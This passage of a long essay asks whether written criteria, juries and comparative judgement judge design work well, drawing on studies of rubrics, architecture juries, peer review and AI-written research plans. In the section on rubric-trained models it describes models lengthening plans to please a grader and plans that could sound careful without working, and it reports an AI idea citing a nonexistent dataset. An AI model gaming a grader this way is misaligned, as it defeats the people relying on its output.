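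If Simon is right, most of the criteria for a good building already exist in architects' memories, in handbooks and among specialists, and people can write them down as they come up. On his account, a person can attend to only a few things at a time, so an architect may not notice that a finished design breaks a requirement it met at an earlier stage. Other suitable criteria may never come to mind. A written list is an easy way to guard against both problems.

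But this argument supports a list that grows with the project over one that a school hands out on the first day, since most requirements come up only after the architect has made some choices. It is also little help in deciding which requirement to give up when two clash. Kees Dorst, a design researcher, has pointed out that many design methods assume that subproblems are independent and that somebody can get an overview of the whole. Simon knew that parts interact, and thought a good procedure would divide the work in a way that disturbed the interactions as little as possible. This would have been difficult in Petra's school, because the gallery changed what counted as a good place for the administration.

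Dorst and Dijkhuis (1995), in *Comparing paradigms for describing design activity*, examined how well the two main ways of describing design, as problem-solving and as reflection, fit the industrial design process. They were especially interested in how closely each matched designers' own experience of designing. That is a sensible way to compare theories of what designers do, but it can't show whether written criteria lead to better verdicts, because a designer might experience her work exactly as Schön describes and still judge it badly.

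### Combining information by formula

Psychologists have better evidence on that question, though it comes from hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. In each sample, experts predicted how well people would do by combining test scores, interviews and similar information in their heads, and a formula combined the same information, or the closest match the researchers could get. In several samples the formula was a plain average of the scores.

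The table gives the correlation between prediction and result, where 0 means the prediction was useless and 1 means it was perfect. A formula fitted to one group usually does a little worse on the next, so the third column gives a stricter estimate that allows for this.

| What they predicted | Formula | Formula, stricter estimate | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance (9 samples) | .44 | .40 | .28 |
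| Promotion and advancement (5) | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training (2) | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| University grades (6) | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic results (3) | .47 | .46 | .46 |

The formula predicted job performance much better than the experts did. On the stricter estimate its lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts never did better on average. In the uncorrected figures for single samples, the formula did better in 24 of 25. The exception was a study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings reached .74 and the formula .54.

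The experts knew the jobs and often had extra information, so their poor showing needs explaining. Kuncel and colleagues think the most likely cause is inconsistency: an expert gives a candidate's past achievements great weight on Monday and less on Tuesday. Let an expert's rating be *J* = *F* + *E*, where *F* is what her own usual weights would give and *E* is her departure from them in this case. If the departures are unrelated both to *F* and to how the candidate turns out, then

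correlation of *J* with the result = correlation of *F* with the result × (spread of *F* ÷ spread of *J*).

Suppose *F* has a standard deviation of 8 points and *E* of 6. *J* then has a standard deviation of √(64 + 36) = 10, and a correlation of .50 falls to .50 × 0.8 = .40. The expert would do better by sticking to her own habits. Her departures from them could raise the correlation if they contained insight, but the earlier research that Kuncel and colleagues review found little or none. In that research, a formula built from an expert's past judgements usually predicted better than the expert did.

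This research applies to juries more than Sadler allowed when he said that marking has no independent result to check against. The "results" that Kuncel and colleagues used were often other people's opinions, such as supervisors' ratings of employees. An architecture school could check which of its jurors' scores best predict what former students' employers or clients say ten years later. The research also makes the choice of weights less worrying. Changing them can reverse the order of two close projects, as could have happened with the Philippine forms, but it usually makes little difference to how well a formula predicts across a large group.

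Somebody still has to look at the library and decide that its entrance deserves 14 out of 20 before the formula can be applied. Kuncel and colleagues think that people are good at collecting information and poor at combining it, which would leave jurors with plenty to do. The studies also don't address Sadler's point about qualities that interact, and such interactions probably matter more for a room than for a set of test scores. In many of the samples, the researchers could fit the weights to known results, whereas a school's committee has to guess them.

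The gain from using formulas is not always large. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, reviewed studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the difference was small or favoured the experts.

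### What a rubric does for a beginner

A list of criteria may help most when the judge knows little. Yuan, Luther and colleagues (2016), in *Almost an Expert*, tested this with 15 students on a design course, each of whom had designed a screen showing the weather for a city. The researchers hired 36 people online to criticise the designs. Twelve had both a design degree and professional experience, and the other 24 counted as novices. The researchers randomly gave some of them a rubric and the rest only an empty comment box. The rubric listed eight principles from the teachers, such as "Provide better visual focus", and an "Other" category. The students then rated the helpfulness of each comment from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or how.

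After adjustment for the students' grades and the critics' vocabulary, novices without the rubric averaged 5.76. Novices with it averaged 6.69, close to the 6.79 that experts averaged without it. Experts with the rubric averaged 7.00, a small gain that could easily have been chance.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that novices with a rubric can give feedback nearly as helpful as an expert's. The averages support this, but with twelve experts the study was too small to show that the two groups were equal. The estimated gap between novices with a rubric and unaided experts was 0.17 points, with a range from 1.28 points in the experts' favour to 0.93 in the novices'.

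The students' ratings have a more serious problem. When a critic chose a principle, the teachers' description of it became part of the comment that the student read, so some of the extra helpfulness came from sentences the teachers had written. The principles also closely matched the assignment's grading scheme, so students had good reason to value comments that repeated them. And the students rated how helpful the comments seemed, not whether the next version of the screen was better.

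Even with the rubric, novices explained their criticisms less well than experts did. Yuan and colleagues found that, among comments students had rated 9 or 10, about half of those from unaided experts gave a strong reason for the criticism, against about a fifth of those from novices with the rubric. One expert explained that a date would save users the effort of working out what "3 weeks" meant, a reason the student can apply to her next project. A novice is more likely to point to the right part of the screen without explaining why it matters.

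A good rubric also needs experts in the field to write it, and a rubric for one kind of design may not suit another, as Krause, Garncarz and colleagues note in *Critique style guide*.

Architecture schools have tried explicit criteria for grades as well as comments. *Transparent Assessment Model in Architecture Design Studio* (Hassanpour and Ani, 2015) introduced a criteria-based grading model at Eastern Mediterranean University in Cyprus. Hassanpour and Ani thought that jurors with different standards made grading harder, and that criteria would make it simpler and more explicit and help students learn. They tested the model with questionnaires and with Rasch measurement, a statistical method that places students and criteria on one scale. In its simplest form, the chance that a student satisfies a criterion depends only on the gap between her ability and the criterion's difficulty. If weak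 students satisfied "response to the site" more often than strong ones, that criterion would stand out, and the school could reword or drop it.

This is an advantage over an unwritten standard, which no one can inspect this way. But the method checks only the criteria on the form. If the school forgot to ask whether visitors could find the door, it would have no marks on that question to analyse.

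### Rubrics for research plans written by a model

AI developers have a strong practical reason to prefer written criteria, because they need far more judgments than experts could supply. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a team mostly from Meta (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write research plans by grading its plans against rubrics taken from published papers.

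One language model read each paper and wrote up to three exercises from it, each with a research goal describing the problem the researchers had faced, 15 draft criteria and a model answer. Another language model cut the criteria to ten and kept the best exercise from each paper. The machine-learning part of the training set came from 6,872 conference papers, and the team built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

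In one exercise, the goal is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. Others check for things the goal leaves out, such as whether the system tries the tools in varied ways.

The model in training was given only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the model from before training then graded the plan using the rubric. A plan satisfied a criterion only if the grader found that the relevant part broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific or having a well-justified rationale. The score was the fraction of criteria satisfied, and training made the model more likely to write plans that scored better than its other attempts at the same goal. The scheme works only if checking a plan against a list is easier than writing a good plan.

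The rubrics also avoid a weakness in Simon's account. He expected most criteria to appear during the work, but a published paper comes from people who have already done the work, so the criteria they discovered late could be listed before the model started writing.

Goel and colleagues then had machine-learning experts spend 225 hours comparing plans from the trained model with plans from the original. The experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70 per cent of the goals and approved 84 per cent of the rubrics. This is good evidence for the approach, because training on a list of criteria produced plans that people also preferred. But the experts were judging written plans, so their preference doesn't show that the experiments would have worked. The evidence is weaker for medicine and the other sciences, where the reported improvement of 12 to 22 per cent comes from other language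 models applying rubrics, a measure close to what the training rewarded.

### The list that leaves something out

Sadler's objection, that no fixed list can contain every quality that matters, applies to all these schemes. Their defenders can reply in several ways.

A school can leave room for an overall mark beside the scores. *Critical Design Strategy*, Roberts, Alnjar and colleagues' (2025) method for criticising charts and other data displays, combines an overall judgement with scores. The critic, who is often the designer, first picks five adjectives from twenty to describe the whole design, then answers 30 questions on topics from the users to the visual marks, and finally works out an average score and reflects on what to change. Kuncel and colleagues similarly suggest that hiring should start from the formula's result, with the expert adjusting it within limits and recording the reason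 for each adjustment. A juror could then add five points for the bus shelter under the library roof, and the student and the school would both know why.

The limits matter because a juror who can change the total by any amount is back to giving a holistic mark. But with narrow limits, the bus shelter may not get the mark it deserves. Written reasons at least allow a school to check after a few years whether its jurors' adjustments picked out the students who did well later.

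Defenders can also revise the list after use. Roberts and colleagues introduced their method around 2017 and changed its questions over years of teaching, during which they estimate more than 300 students used it. Revision can fix faults that somebody notices, but it comes too late for the student whose good idea exposed the gap. It also makes marks harder to compare from one year to the next.

The most modest reply is to use the criteria to direct attention, without adding up scores. Roberts and colleagues found that students who criticised charts often wrote things like "I like it", and a list of questions gives such students somewhere to start. This fits what the rubric did for Yuan's novices, and it avoids most of Sadler's objections to totals. But it gives up much of what made explicit criteria attractive, because a student can't appeal against a mark that nobody calculated. A list can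 also draw attention away from what it leaves out, since a critic with thirty questions to answer may not think to ask others.

These replies are weaker when the list is used to train a model. Goel and colleagues found in early experiments that plans grew much longer during training. A longer plan is likely to touch on more of the criteria, and language models used as judges tend to favour length. The researchers therefore let the model reason at any length but penalised final plans over a strict limit. They could make this revision after use because excess length is easy to see. It would be much harder to notice that plans had come to describe controls that sound careful enough to satisfy the grader but would not work.

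A student may also write for the rubric, but she has other reasons to design well and meets each list only a few times. Training on thousands of goals pushes a model towards whatever raises the score, so even a small gap between what the list rewards and what makes a plan good can have a large effect. Programmers see the same problem in code that passes every test but nobody wants to use. The overall mark can't help much during training, because expert readers are slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues kept their expert readers for the final evaluation.

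Their rubrics can also penalise a good plan for being different. One criterion in the documentation exercise requires the system to decide when to stop editing by comparing successive versions of the text. A plan to stop once the tools worked reliably might be just as good, but a strict grader would mark it down for not using the published method. Goel and colleagues leave judgements of novelty and value to the human researchers who set the goals, so they don't claim that the rubric covers everything. The best place to look for missing criteria may be the 30 per cent of goals for which the experts did not prefer the trained model's plan.

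## Whether jurors agree, and whether the work they favour proves good

A verdict is not worth much if it depends on who was judging, yet schools that use juries or rubrics seldom check whether theirs do. Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands is an exception. Van den Heuvel and Bohm (2023), in *Exploring The Reliability, Time Efficiency, And Fairness Of Comparative Judgement*, had teachers there judge some of the applicants to the undergraduate architecture course in two ways.

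The official assessment used a rubric. The course had 820 applicants and admitted 450. Each applicant submitted two drawings and a supporting text, which two teachers marked, one from the architecture department and one from urbanism. In 69 cases their marks differed by at least nine points out of 30, so the course coordinator marked the work too.

Van den Heuvel and Bohm measured the teachers' agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the submissions rather than between the markers. It is 1 if two teachers always give the same submission the same mark, and about 0 if their marks for one submission are no closer than their marks for two submissions picked at random. The Delft teachers scored 0.46, so more than half of the variation came from the markers.

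The figure was about zero for the 69 disputed submissions, but this is not very informative because the school had picked out exactly the submissions on which the teachers disagreed.

### Ranking without marks

Thirteen of the teachers then judged a random sample of 40 submissions again by comparative judgement. In this method, a program shows a teacher two submissions and the teacher picks the better one instead of giving marks. The program repeats this with other pairs and other teachers until it can rank all the work. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone published the idea in 1927. Its main attraction is that a harsh judge and a lenient one can still agree on which of two submissions is better, even if one thinks both are poor and the other thinks both are good.

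The program gives each submission a score that best explains who beat whom. If A has the score *a* and B the score *b*, the usual model puts the chance that a judge prefers A at

1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

When the scores are equal, A should win half of the comparisons. When A is 0.7 ahead, it should win about two in three, and when it is 2 ahead, nearly nine in ten.

The program also estimates the uncertainty in each score and uses this to calculate the ranking's reliability. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) gives an example from the project at Goldsmiths, University of London, that turned the method into a practical tool. Twenty-eight judges compared 357 portfolios of school design work. The scores had a standard deviation of nearly 3, and the typical uncertainty in a score was 0.67. Squaring these gives variances of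 about 9 and 0.45, so the reliability, or the share of the variance not due to uncertainty, was (9 − 0.45) ÷ 9 = 0.95.

At Delft the same calculation gave 0.61. Van den Heuvel and Bohm had aimed for 0.7, the usual minimum for an assessment that counts.

The two methods agreed on most of the decisions. Of the 40 submissions, 21 came from applicants whom the school had admitted. If it had taken the top 21 in the new ranking, it would have kept 17 of them and replaced the other four. Drawing lots would have kept about 21 × 21 ÷ 40 = 11, so the agreement is a good deal better than chance. Among the admitted applicants, however, the two rankings were almost unrelated. We should expect some of this, because two rankings agree less over a narrow range of quality than over a wide one. It still means that neither method was good at telling the best applicants from the merely good.

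Eleven of the thirteen teachers came from urbanism, and many looked at the drawings without reading the text. They may have been judging something slightly different from what the rubric covered, so the four refusals don't show which method was wrong.

### How many markers it takes

Van den Heuvel and Bohm conclude that comparative judgement could be more reliable than a rubric, though they concede that 0.61 and 0.46 are different kinds of measure. The difference matters because the 0.61 comes from a ranking based on several teachers' comparisons, 14 to 16 for each submission, while the 0.46 comes from one teacher's marks, or at most the average of two teachers' marks.

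We can work out what happens when more people mark. Let *V* be the variation in marks that comes from the submissions and *E* the variation that comes from the markers, so that one marker's reliability is *r* = *V* ÷ (*V* + *E*). If *k* teachers mark independently and the school averages their marks, *V* stays the same. The teachers' individual quirks partly cancel out, which shrinks *E* to *E* ÷ *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

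*V* ÷ (*V* + *E* ÷ *k*) = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliable the average of several markers' scores would be. With a correlation of *r* = 0.46 between single markers, the reliability would be 0.92 ÷ 1.46 = 0.63 for two markers and 2.3 ÷ 2.84 = 0.81 for five.

But an intraclass correlation can describe either a single marker or the average of a pair, and van den Heuvel and Bohm don't specify which theirs describes. If 0.46 is the pair's figure, reversing the formula gives 0.46 ÷ (2 − 0.46) = 0.30 for one marker.

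| Rubric markers averaged | If 0.46 is one marker's reliability | If 0.46 is the pair's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

On the first reading, the two teachers who marked each submission were together slightly more reliable than the new ranking. On the second, the school would have needed four markers to match the ranking and ten to reach a reliability of 0.8. The Delft figures therefore don't establish that comparison is more reliable than a rubric, and may show only that many judges are more reliable than two.

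The formula also assumes that markers make errors independently. If ten teachers all overrate the same fashionable style of drawing, averaging their marks will not remove the error, and their agreement will make the marks look more reliable. The same applies when jurors talk before marking, because one persuasive juror can move everyone's marks in the same direction.

### Doubts about the reliability figure

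Comparative judgement could still be the better choice if its extra judgements take little time. The Delft teachers took 27 minutes on average to compare 25 pairs. They reported spending between one and twelve hours marking 32 to 67 submissions with the rubric.

How many comparisons a school needs depends on whether it can trust the program's reliability figure, and Kimbell describes how that figure came into question. Some of these programs, including the one from Goldsmiths, are "adaptive". After the first rounds they stop pairing work at random and match each piece with others of similar standing. This saves time, because judges learn little from comparing an excellent portfolio with a dreadful one. But luck in the early rounds then affects which comparisons come next, and the scores can exaggerate the differences between pieces. The reliability figure rises with the spread of the scores,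 so it then comes out too high.

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, an examinations body, found this inflation in simulations in 2015. A test on real essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification, also suggested it. Two teams of judges ranked the same essays separately. The program reported a reliability of 0.95, but the correlation between the teams' rankings was only 0.64. A school that saw only the 0.95 would not have known that another team would have ranked the essays noticeably differently.

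The company that ran the software then stopped pairing pieces that were too close in quality. Its researchers advised against trusting the figure until the judges had completed about 15 rounds. Bramley told Kimbell he thought this sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble, since random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more judging. Delft used a different adaptive program and stopped at about 15 comparisons per submission, so its 0.61 may be slightly too high.

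Other researchers recommend many more comparisons. In *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement to assess student work*, an editorial to a collection of studies, De Maeyer, Van Daal and colleagues (2023) pass on advice from one of the simulations to compare each piece 41 times. Two of the editors founded Comproved, the program that Delft used, but take no money from it, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the work involved.

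Following that advice for all 820 Delft applicants would require 820 × 41 ÷ 2 = 16,810 pairs, or about 390 for each of the 43 teachers who did the original marking. At the pace of the trial, each teacher would need seven hours, well within the range they reported for marking with the rubric. The school would therefore lose most of the time saved if it wanted a reliability figure it could trust.

### Judges who agreed without understanding

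A better test of judging without criteria is to have two groups of judges rank the same work and compare the rankings. Jones and Alcock, in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, did this with mathematics students at Loughborough University in England. The students had 15 minutes to describe an unfamiliar function on one side of paper. Then 193 of them compared pairs of answers online and chose the one in each pair that showed the better conceptual understanding. They had no criteria for judging, though while preparing for the test they had seen a list of seven questions to think about, such as whether every statement was correct.

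Jones and Alcock split the students into two groups at random, and the groups' rankings correlated at 0.72. The rankings of two groups of experts, made up of lecturers and postgraduate mathematicians, correlated at 0.86. The students' ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.77. These are good results for a quality as vague as conceptual understanding. However, in all 29 cases where the program happened to show a student her own answer, she chose it, and Jones and Alcock removed those judgements.

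Nine doctoral students in social science who had never studied calculus also judged the answers. They could not follow the mathematics and explained their choices by the layout and the diagrams, but their ranking still correlated with the experts' at 0.64. Longer answers tended to be better, so judges who favoured length and neatness often chose the better answer by accident.

The novices also had the highest reliability of any group, 0.97 by the program's calculation, against 0.93 and 0.89 for the two groups of experts. There were only nine novices, each making about 135 comparisons, so part of this may come from a few people repeatedly applying the same simple habits. Still, it is the clearest evidence here that agreement is a poor sign of understanding. Architecture jurors who all respond to handsome drawings may likewise agree without understanding the designs, though they will often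 pick good ones if the students who draw well are mostly the ones who design well.

De Maeyer and colleagues mention an experiment with a similar result, in which handwriting influenced judges who were comparing exam answers. So irrelevant features can still influence judges when they compare work in pairs.

Comparing pieces of work does seem to help people who have no criteria. In Jones and Wheadon (2015), students who compared pairs got acceptable results, while students who judged each piece singly were unreliable and inaccurate. A design jury usually judges singly, so when it sees twenty library designs in a row, it has to remember the ninth while looking at the fifteenth. It could pin up all twenty at the end and compare them, which would be easy because they answer the same brief.

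Comparison alone can't give a student a reason for their work's ranking. Gray, Rahat and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering Transparency to Ranking in Educational Assessment via Bayesian Comparative Judgement*, acknowledge the complaint that the method is a black box. Their version reports a confidence level for each place in the ranking and can produce a separate ranking for each learning outcome. At Delft, the school could use the confidence levels to look again at applicants whose places were in doubt. Separate rankings bring back explicit criteria, along with much the same questions about what the list leaves out and how to weigh its items.

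### Averages that hide disagreement

In the Philippine study of architecture juries, Santos collected marks for 109 second-year students over three semesters and tested whether the jurors agreed. He concluded that they agreed on three of the five projects he could test with both classes combined, and on all five for one of the classes taken alone.

He used F-tests, which compare the average marks of several jurors and ask whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. If they weren't, he counted the marks as reliable. But an average can't show whether two jurors agree about any particular student. Suppose two jurors mark the same four projects:

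| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Project 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 77.5 |
| Second juror | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 77.5 |

The averages are identical, so the marks would count as reliable under Santos's test, even though the jurors ranked the projects in exactly opposite orders. Conversely, if the second juror had given 60, 65, 70 and 75, the two would have ranked the designs identically. With enough students, though, the marks would count as unreliable because one juror is ten points harsher.

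Treating "no significant difference" as agreement is also a problem because a test detects fewer differences when it has less data. Santos's jurors differed significantly on two of the five projects when he combined the classes, but on none when he tested one class alone. That class may have been easier to mark, but a school could make almost any jury appear to agree by testing it on only a few students.

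Anyone with Santos's original marking sheets could still calculate how closely each juror's ranking of the projects matched the others', which is what the Delft and Loughborough figures measure.

Six of the seven jurors answered a questionnaire, and only two of them thought that jurors' total marks should ideally be close. One wrote that the jury's function "is sometimes to look at a project in a different light". This view is reasonable and a good reason to invite jurors with different backgrounds, but a school that wants this variety needs more jurors. If each juror's marks have a reliability of 0.30, the combined marks of a panel of five have a reliability of only 0.68, so a student's grade will still depend a good deal on which jurors attended.

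Pavlovic (2021), in *An Analysis of Grading Discrepancy in Architectural Juries*, followed 29 students at a Turkish university through two interim juries and a final one, comparing each juror's own mark with the grade the jury settled on. The average gap fell from about 25 per cent at the first jury to 16 per cent at the second and 13 per cent at the last. Pavlovic suggests that finished designs are easier to judge and that jurors who work together come to share standards.

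Both explanations are plausible, but the gap is a strange measure of accuracy because he treats the jury's decision as the correct answer. If two jurors give 60 and 80 and settle on 70, each is about 14 per cent out. If the senior juror insists on 80, his error is zero and his colleague's is 25 per cent. The figures therefore can't show whether the jurors were learning to see the work better or to defer to each other.

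### Research's own juries

Scientists face the same difficulty when they decide which papers to publish. Reviewers usually have some written criteria and give scores and reasons, but nobody has a complete list of what makes a paper worth reading. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tested how much decisions depended on the reviewers. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked separately.

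Of the 166 papers, 22 were accepted by both committees, 101 were rejected by both, and 43 were accepted by only one. The second committee rejected half of the 44 papers that the first accepted. Two committees that accepted the same numbers at random would have had about 11 papers in common, so the reviewers agreed more than chance would predict, but less than authors might hope.

The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Alina Beygelzimer and her fellow chairs reported that the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them, and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviews again. The result was almost the same as seven years earlier, although the field had become much larger.

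Delft was admitting about half of its applicants, while NeurIPS was accepting roughly a quarter of its papers, so the fact that Delft's teachers would have changed only four places in 21 doesn't show that they are better judges than machine-learning researchers. The 2021 chairs concluded that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, and the same should be true of a more selective school. Many papers near the dividing line are about equally good, so a small difference of opinion can move one across it.

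We can roughly allow for this by measuring how far each pair of verdicts got from chance towards perfect agreement. At Delft, the two methods chose 17 of the same applicants, where chance would have given 11 and perfect agreement 21, so they got six tenths of the way. At NeurIPS in 2014, the committees chose 22 of the same papers, where chance would have given 11 and perfect agreement about 43, so they got a third of the way. Delft had the advantage that many teachers contributed to each place in the new ranking, whereas only a few reviewers read each paper.

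Cortes and Lawrence later estimated that about half of the variation in the 2014 reviewers' scores was subjective, which is close to Delft's figure if 0.46 describes one marker. Among accepted papers, they found that the scores were unrelated to later citations. Among rejected papers that were published elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

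Citations are a rough measure, because famous authors and fashionable topics also attract them. But the pattern makes sense, because one serious mistake is usually enough to make a paper bad, and a reviewer can find it. To recognise a very good paper, the reviewer has to predict what other people will do with it. The same may well be true of buildings, since it is easier to notice a missing staircase than to predict which library people will love.

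### Whether the winners turn out well

Design competitions allow a better check on a jury's choices than student projects do, because student projects aren't built. A competition jury chooses among several serious proposals for the same site, and the winner is then built.

In 1983 a jury chose the American architect Peter Eisenman over four rivals to design an arts centre at Ohio State University, now the Wexner Center. Jack Nasar, who taught city planning at the university, and a colleague showed the five competing designs to members of the public, and the jury's winner was among the least popular. The centre opened in 1989 to great interest from architects, but its galleries let in more sunlight than was safe for some of the art, and in the early 2000s the centre closed them for a long renovation.

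The jury could have checked the sunlight on the drawings, but not whether the building would be admired. One building proves little, though, and a losing design might have had worse faults that nobody discovered because it was never built. In his 1999 book *Design by Competition*, Nasar compared winners and losers from about a century of competitions and concluded that the winners had not stood the test of time better than the entries they beat. This is a more serious charge, because people often defend an unpopular choice by saying that the jury sees further than the public and that taste will catch up. Still, people who judge old designs mainly from pictures can miss a great deal, such as how a building works inside, and they can't see what the client asked the jury to look for. A university that wants a famous building, for example, may be content with one that its students dislike.

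Laypeople and architects differ in more than how much they know. Gifford, Hine and colleagues (2002), in *Why architects and laypersons judge buildings differently*, asked both groups to rate 42 large contemporary buildings for overall beauty and for six other qualities, including clarity, friendliness and originality. They also had 59 physical features of each building scored separately, so they could work out which features were associated with which impressions in each group.

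Architects and laypeople read the same features differently. Suppose a long plain wall makes a building seem clear to architects and unfriendly to laypeople. The two groups may both like clarity and friendliness, but they will disagree about whether the building is beautiful. A juror will not remove the disagreement by explaining that the wall is there to give clarity, because the laypeople did not overlook anything.

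Architects might still serve the public well if they could predict its reactions. In *Architects Predict Lay Evaluations of Large Contemporary Buildings*, Brown and Gifford (2001) asked practising architects to guess how laypeople would rate a set of large modern buildings. Overall, the guesses matched the laypeople's ratings poorly. Brown and Gifford think the architects could not put aside their own idea of what makes a building friendly or meaningful. The most accurate architects connected these qualities with beauty in much the same way as laypeople did.

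This weakens one argument for juries, that critics can stand in for a building's users, but mainly where the question is what users like. An architect who imagines getting a pushchair through a door is relying on measurements, and he may judge this well even if he has no idea what the parent thinks of the façade.

Architects seem to acquire some of this difference at school. In 1996 Margaret Wilson compared the preferences of students at different stages in two British schools of architecture, and found that they shifted during the course towards tastes characteristic of the school. Her results fit the complaint that juries train students in a house style, though the shift could also mean that students were learning to notice more. Either way, two jurors from the same school are not independent judges, and under the Spearman-Brown formula their shared taste counts as agreement about the work.

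None of this makes the public's preferences the right standard. People rating photographs of large buildings have not worked in them, and a popular façade can hide miserable offices. An architect can reasonably claim to know more about how a plan will work. But the school or the client should then test the architect's judgement of plans, and shouldn't assume that someone who is good at plans also knows what will please the neighbours.

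### When to trust a juror's intuition

Daniel Kahneman, known for showing how often intuition misleads people, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuition of fire commanders, spent several years trying to settle their differences. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they found that they mostly agreed. They thought a person's intuition deserves trust if the surroundings are regular enough that visible signs reliably predict what happens later, and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

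Fire commanders and hospital nurses often meet both conditions. A nurse who thinks a baby looks ill finds out within hours whether she was right. People who predict political events decades ahead meet neither, however clever or experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide, because a person can feel just as sure in an irregular situation as in a regular one. They also noted that the same professional may have skill in some parts of the job and none in others.

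Buildings are regular in many respects. A corridor of a certain width feels narrow to most people, and a deep room with one small window is gloomy. So the first condition often holds, at least for light, size and movement. It holds less well for predicting whether a neighbourhood will like a new library, which depends on rents, the bus route and who runs the library.

Jurors get little feedback on whether their judgments of student work are right. Suppose a juror tells a student that readers will never find the entrance to her library. The library is never built, so he could make the same criticism for thirty years without finding out whether it was correct. The feedback he does get is immediate and comes from the other jurors, who nod or disagree. If people learn the signs that their feedback rewards, a juror will become very good at predicting what other jurors think.

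Long service on juries could make architects increasingly agree with one another without making them better at predicting how a building will work. That would explain much of the evidence. Glanville's recollection that critics rarely disagreed about how good a project was would then be true, but their agreement would not be a strong sign that the project was good. The evidence does not show that this happens, because nobody has followed jurors for long enough to compare their verdicts with how the work turned out.

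A studio teacher gets better feedback on whether advice helps a student continue than on whether the resulting building would be good. When Quist suggested three terraces, he could have learned within a week whether Petra had been able to carry on. After some years of such feedback, a teacher may well have a sound intuition about what will get a stuck student moving, but this skill is separate from knowing whether the school would be pleasant for children.

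Practising architects are somewhere in between. They visit their buildings and hear from clients about problems such as leaking roofs, but this feedback comes years after the design decisions and is mostly about practical faults. They hear much less from visitors who found the entrance hall intimidating and didn't come back. Jurors could improve their own feedback by writing down their predictions, then returning to buildings a few years after they open and asking the people who use them how well they work.

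A student or client deciding how far to trust a juror could therefore ask how he learned to make that kind of judgement. A juror who says that a staircase will feel cramped has climbed hundreds of staircases and could tell at once whether each one felt as he expected. When he says that the town will come to love the building, he is probably relying on what he learned from other architects.

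## Whether AI-produced work can be judged by reading it

Quist learned what would work on Petra's hill by drawing on it. Schön's account implies that any reviewer learns a work's worth in much the same way, by changing it or trying it out. People who review the work of AI systems often just read it, hoping that an expert can judge it by reading. Researchers have tested whether experts can do this with research ideas, computer code and whole papers.

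### Ideas before and after the experiment

Si, Hashimoto and Yang made the most direct comparison in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They started with existing ideas for research on prompting, which means wording instructions so that a language model answers better. Human researchers had written some of the ideas, and a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the rest. Experts had already scored them all from the text alone.

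Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each one an idea, picked at random from the topics the researcher had chosen, without revealing whether a person or an AI had written it. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 received an AI one. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

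| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as text | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as text | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The experts who had only the text preferred the AI's ideas on every measure. After the experiments, the AI's ideas scored lower than the human ideas on every measure, though with 43 projects that reversal could be chance. There is much stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further. The overall score of the human ideas fell by 0.6, perhaps because reviewers expect more of a paper than of a proposal, while that of the AI ideas fell by 2.0.

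A reviewer choosing among plans also needs to know whether the ideas that read best turned out best. They hardly did, as the correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. Small samples give rough correlations, and inconsistent scoring pushes them towards zero, so there could still be a modest link. But reading was a poor guide to the human ideas too, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't come only from AI's way of writing.

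The first reviewers knew they were guessing. One wrote that an AI idea was "pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on the experiments. A reviewer was excited about another AI idea because it called for native speakers of several languages to judge the model's answers. The researcher who carried it out replaced them with an automatic judge, and a later reviewer complained about this. Researchers made the same replacement for five other AI ideas and for no human ideas, but the main result held when Si and colleagues left out all six.

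One AI-produced idea relied partly on a dataset that did not exist. A reader might have caught this by searching for the dataset, which is a very small step in carrying out the plan.

All the ideas were about prompting, and the model dates from 2024. Newer models may well write ideas that survive better, but nobody has repeated the study with them on this scale.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can run the code they review, but design jurors can't try out a proposed library building. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, and the program's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the program. Many tests of AI don't involve maintainers and count a change as successful if the program then passes automatic checks.

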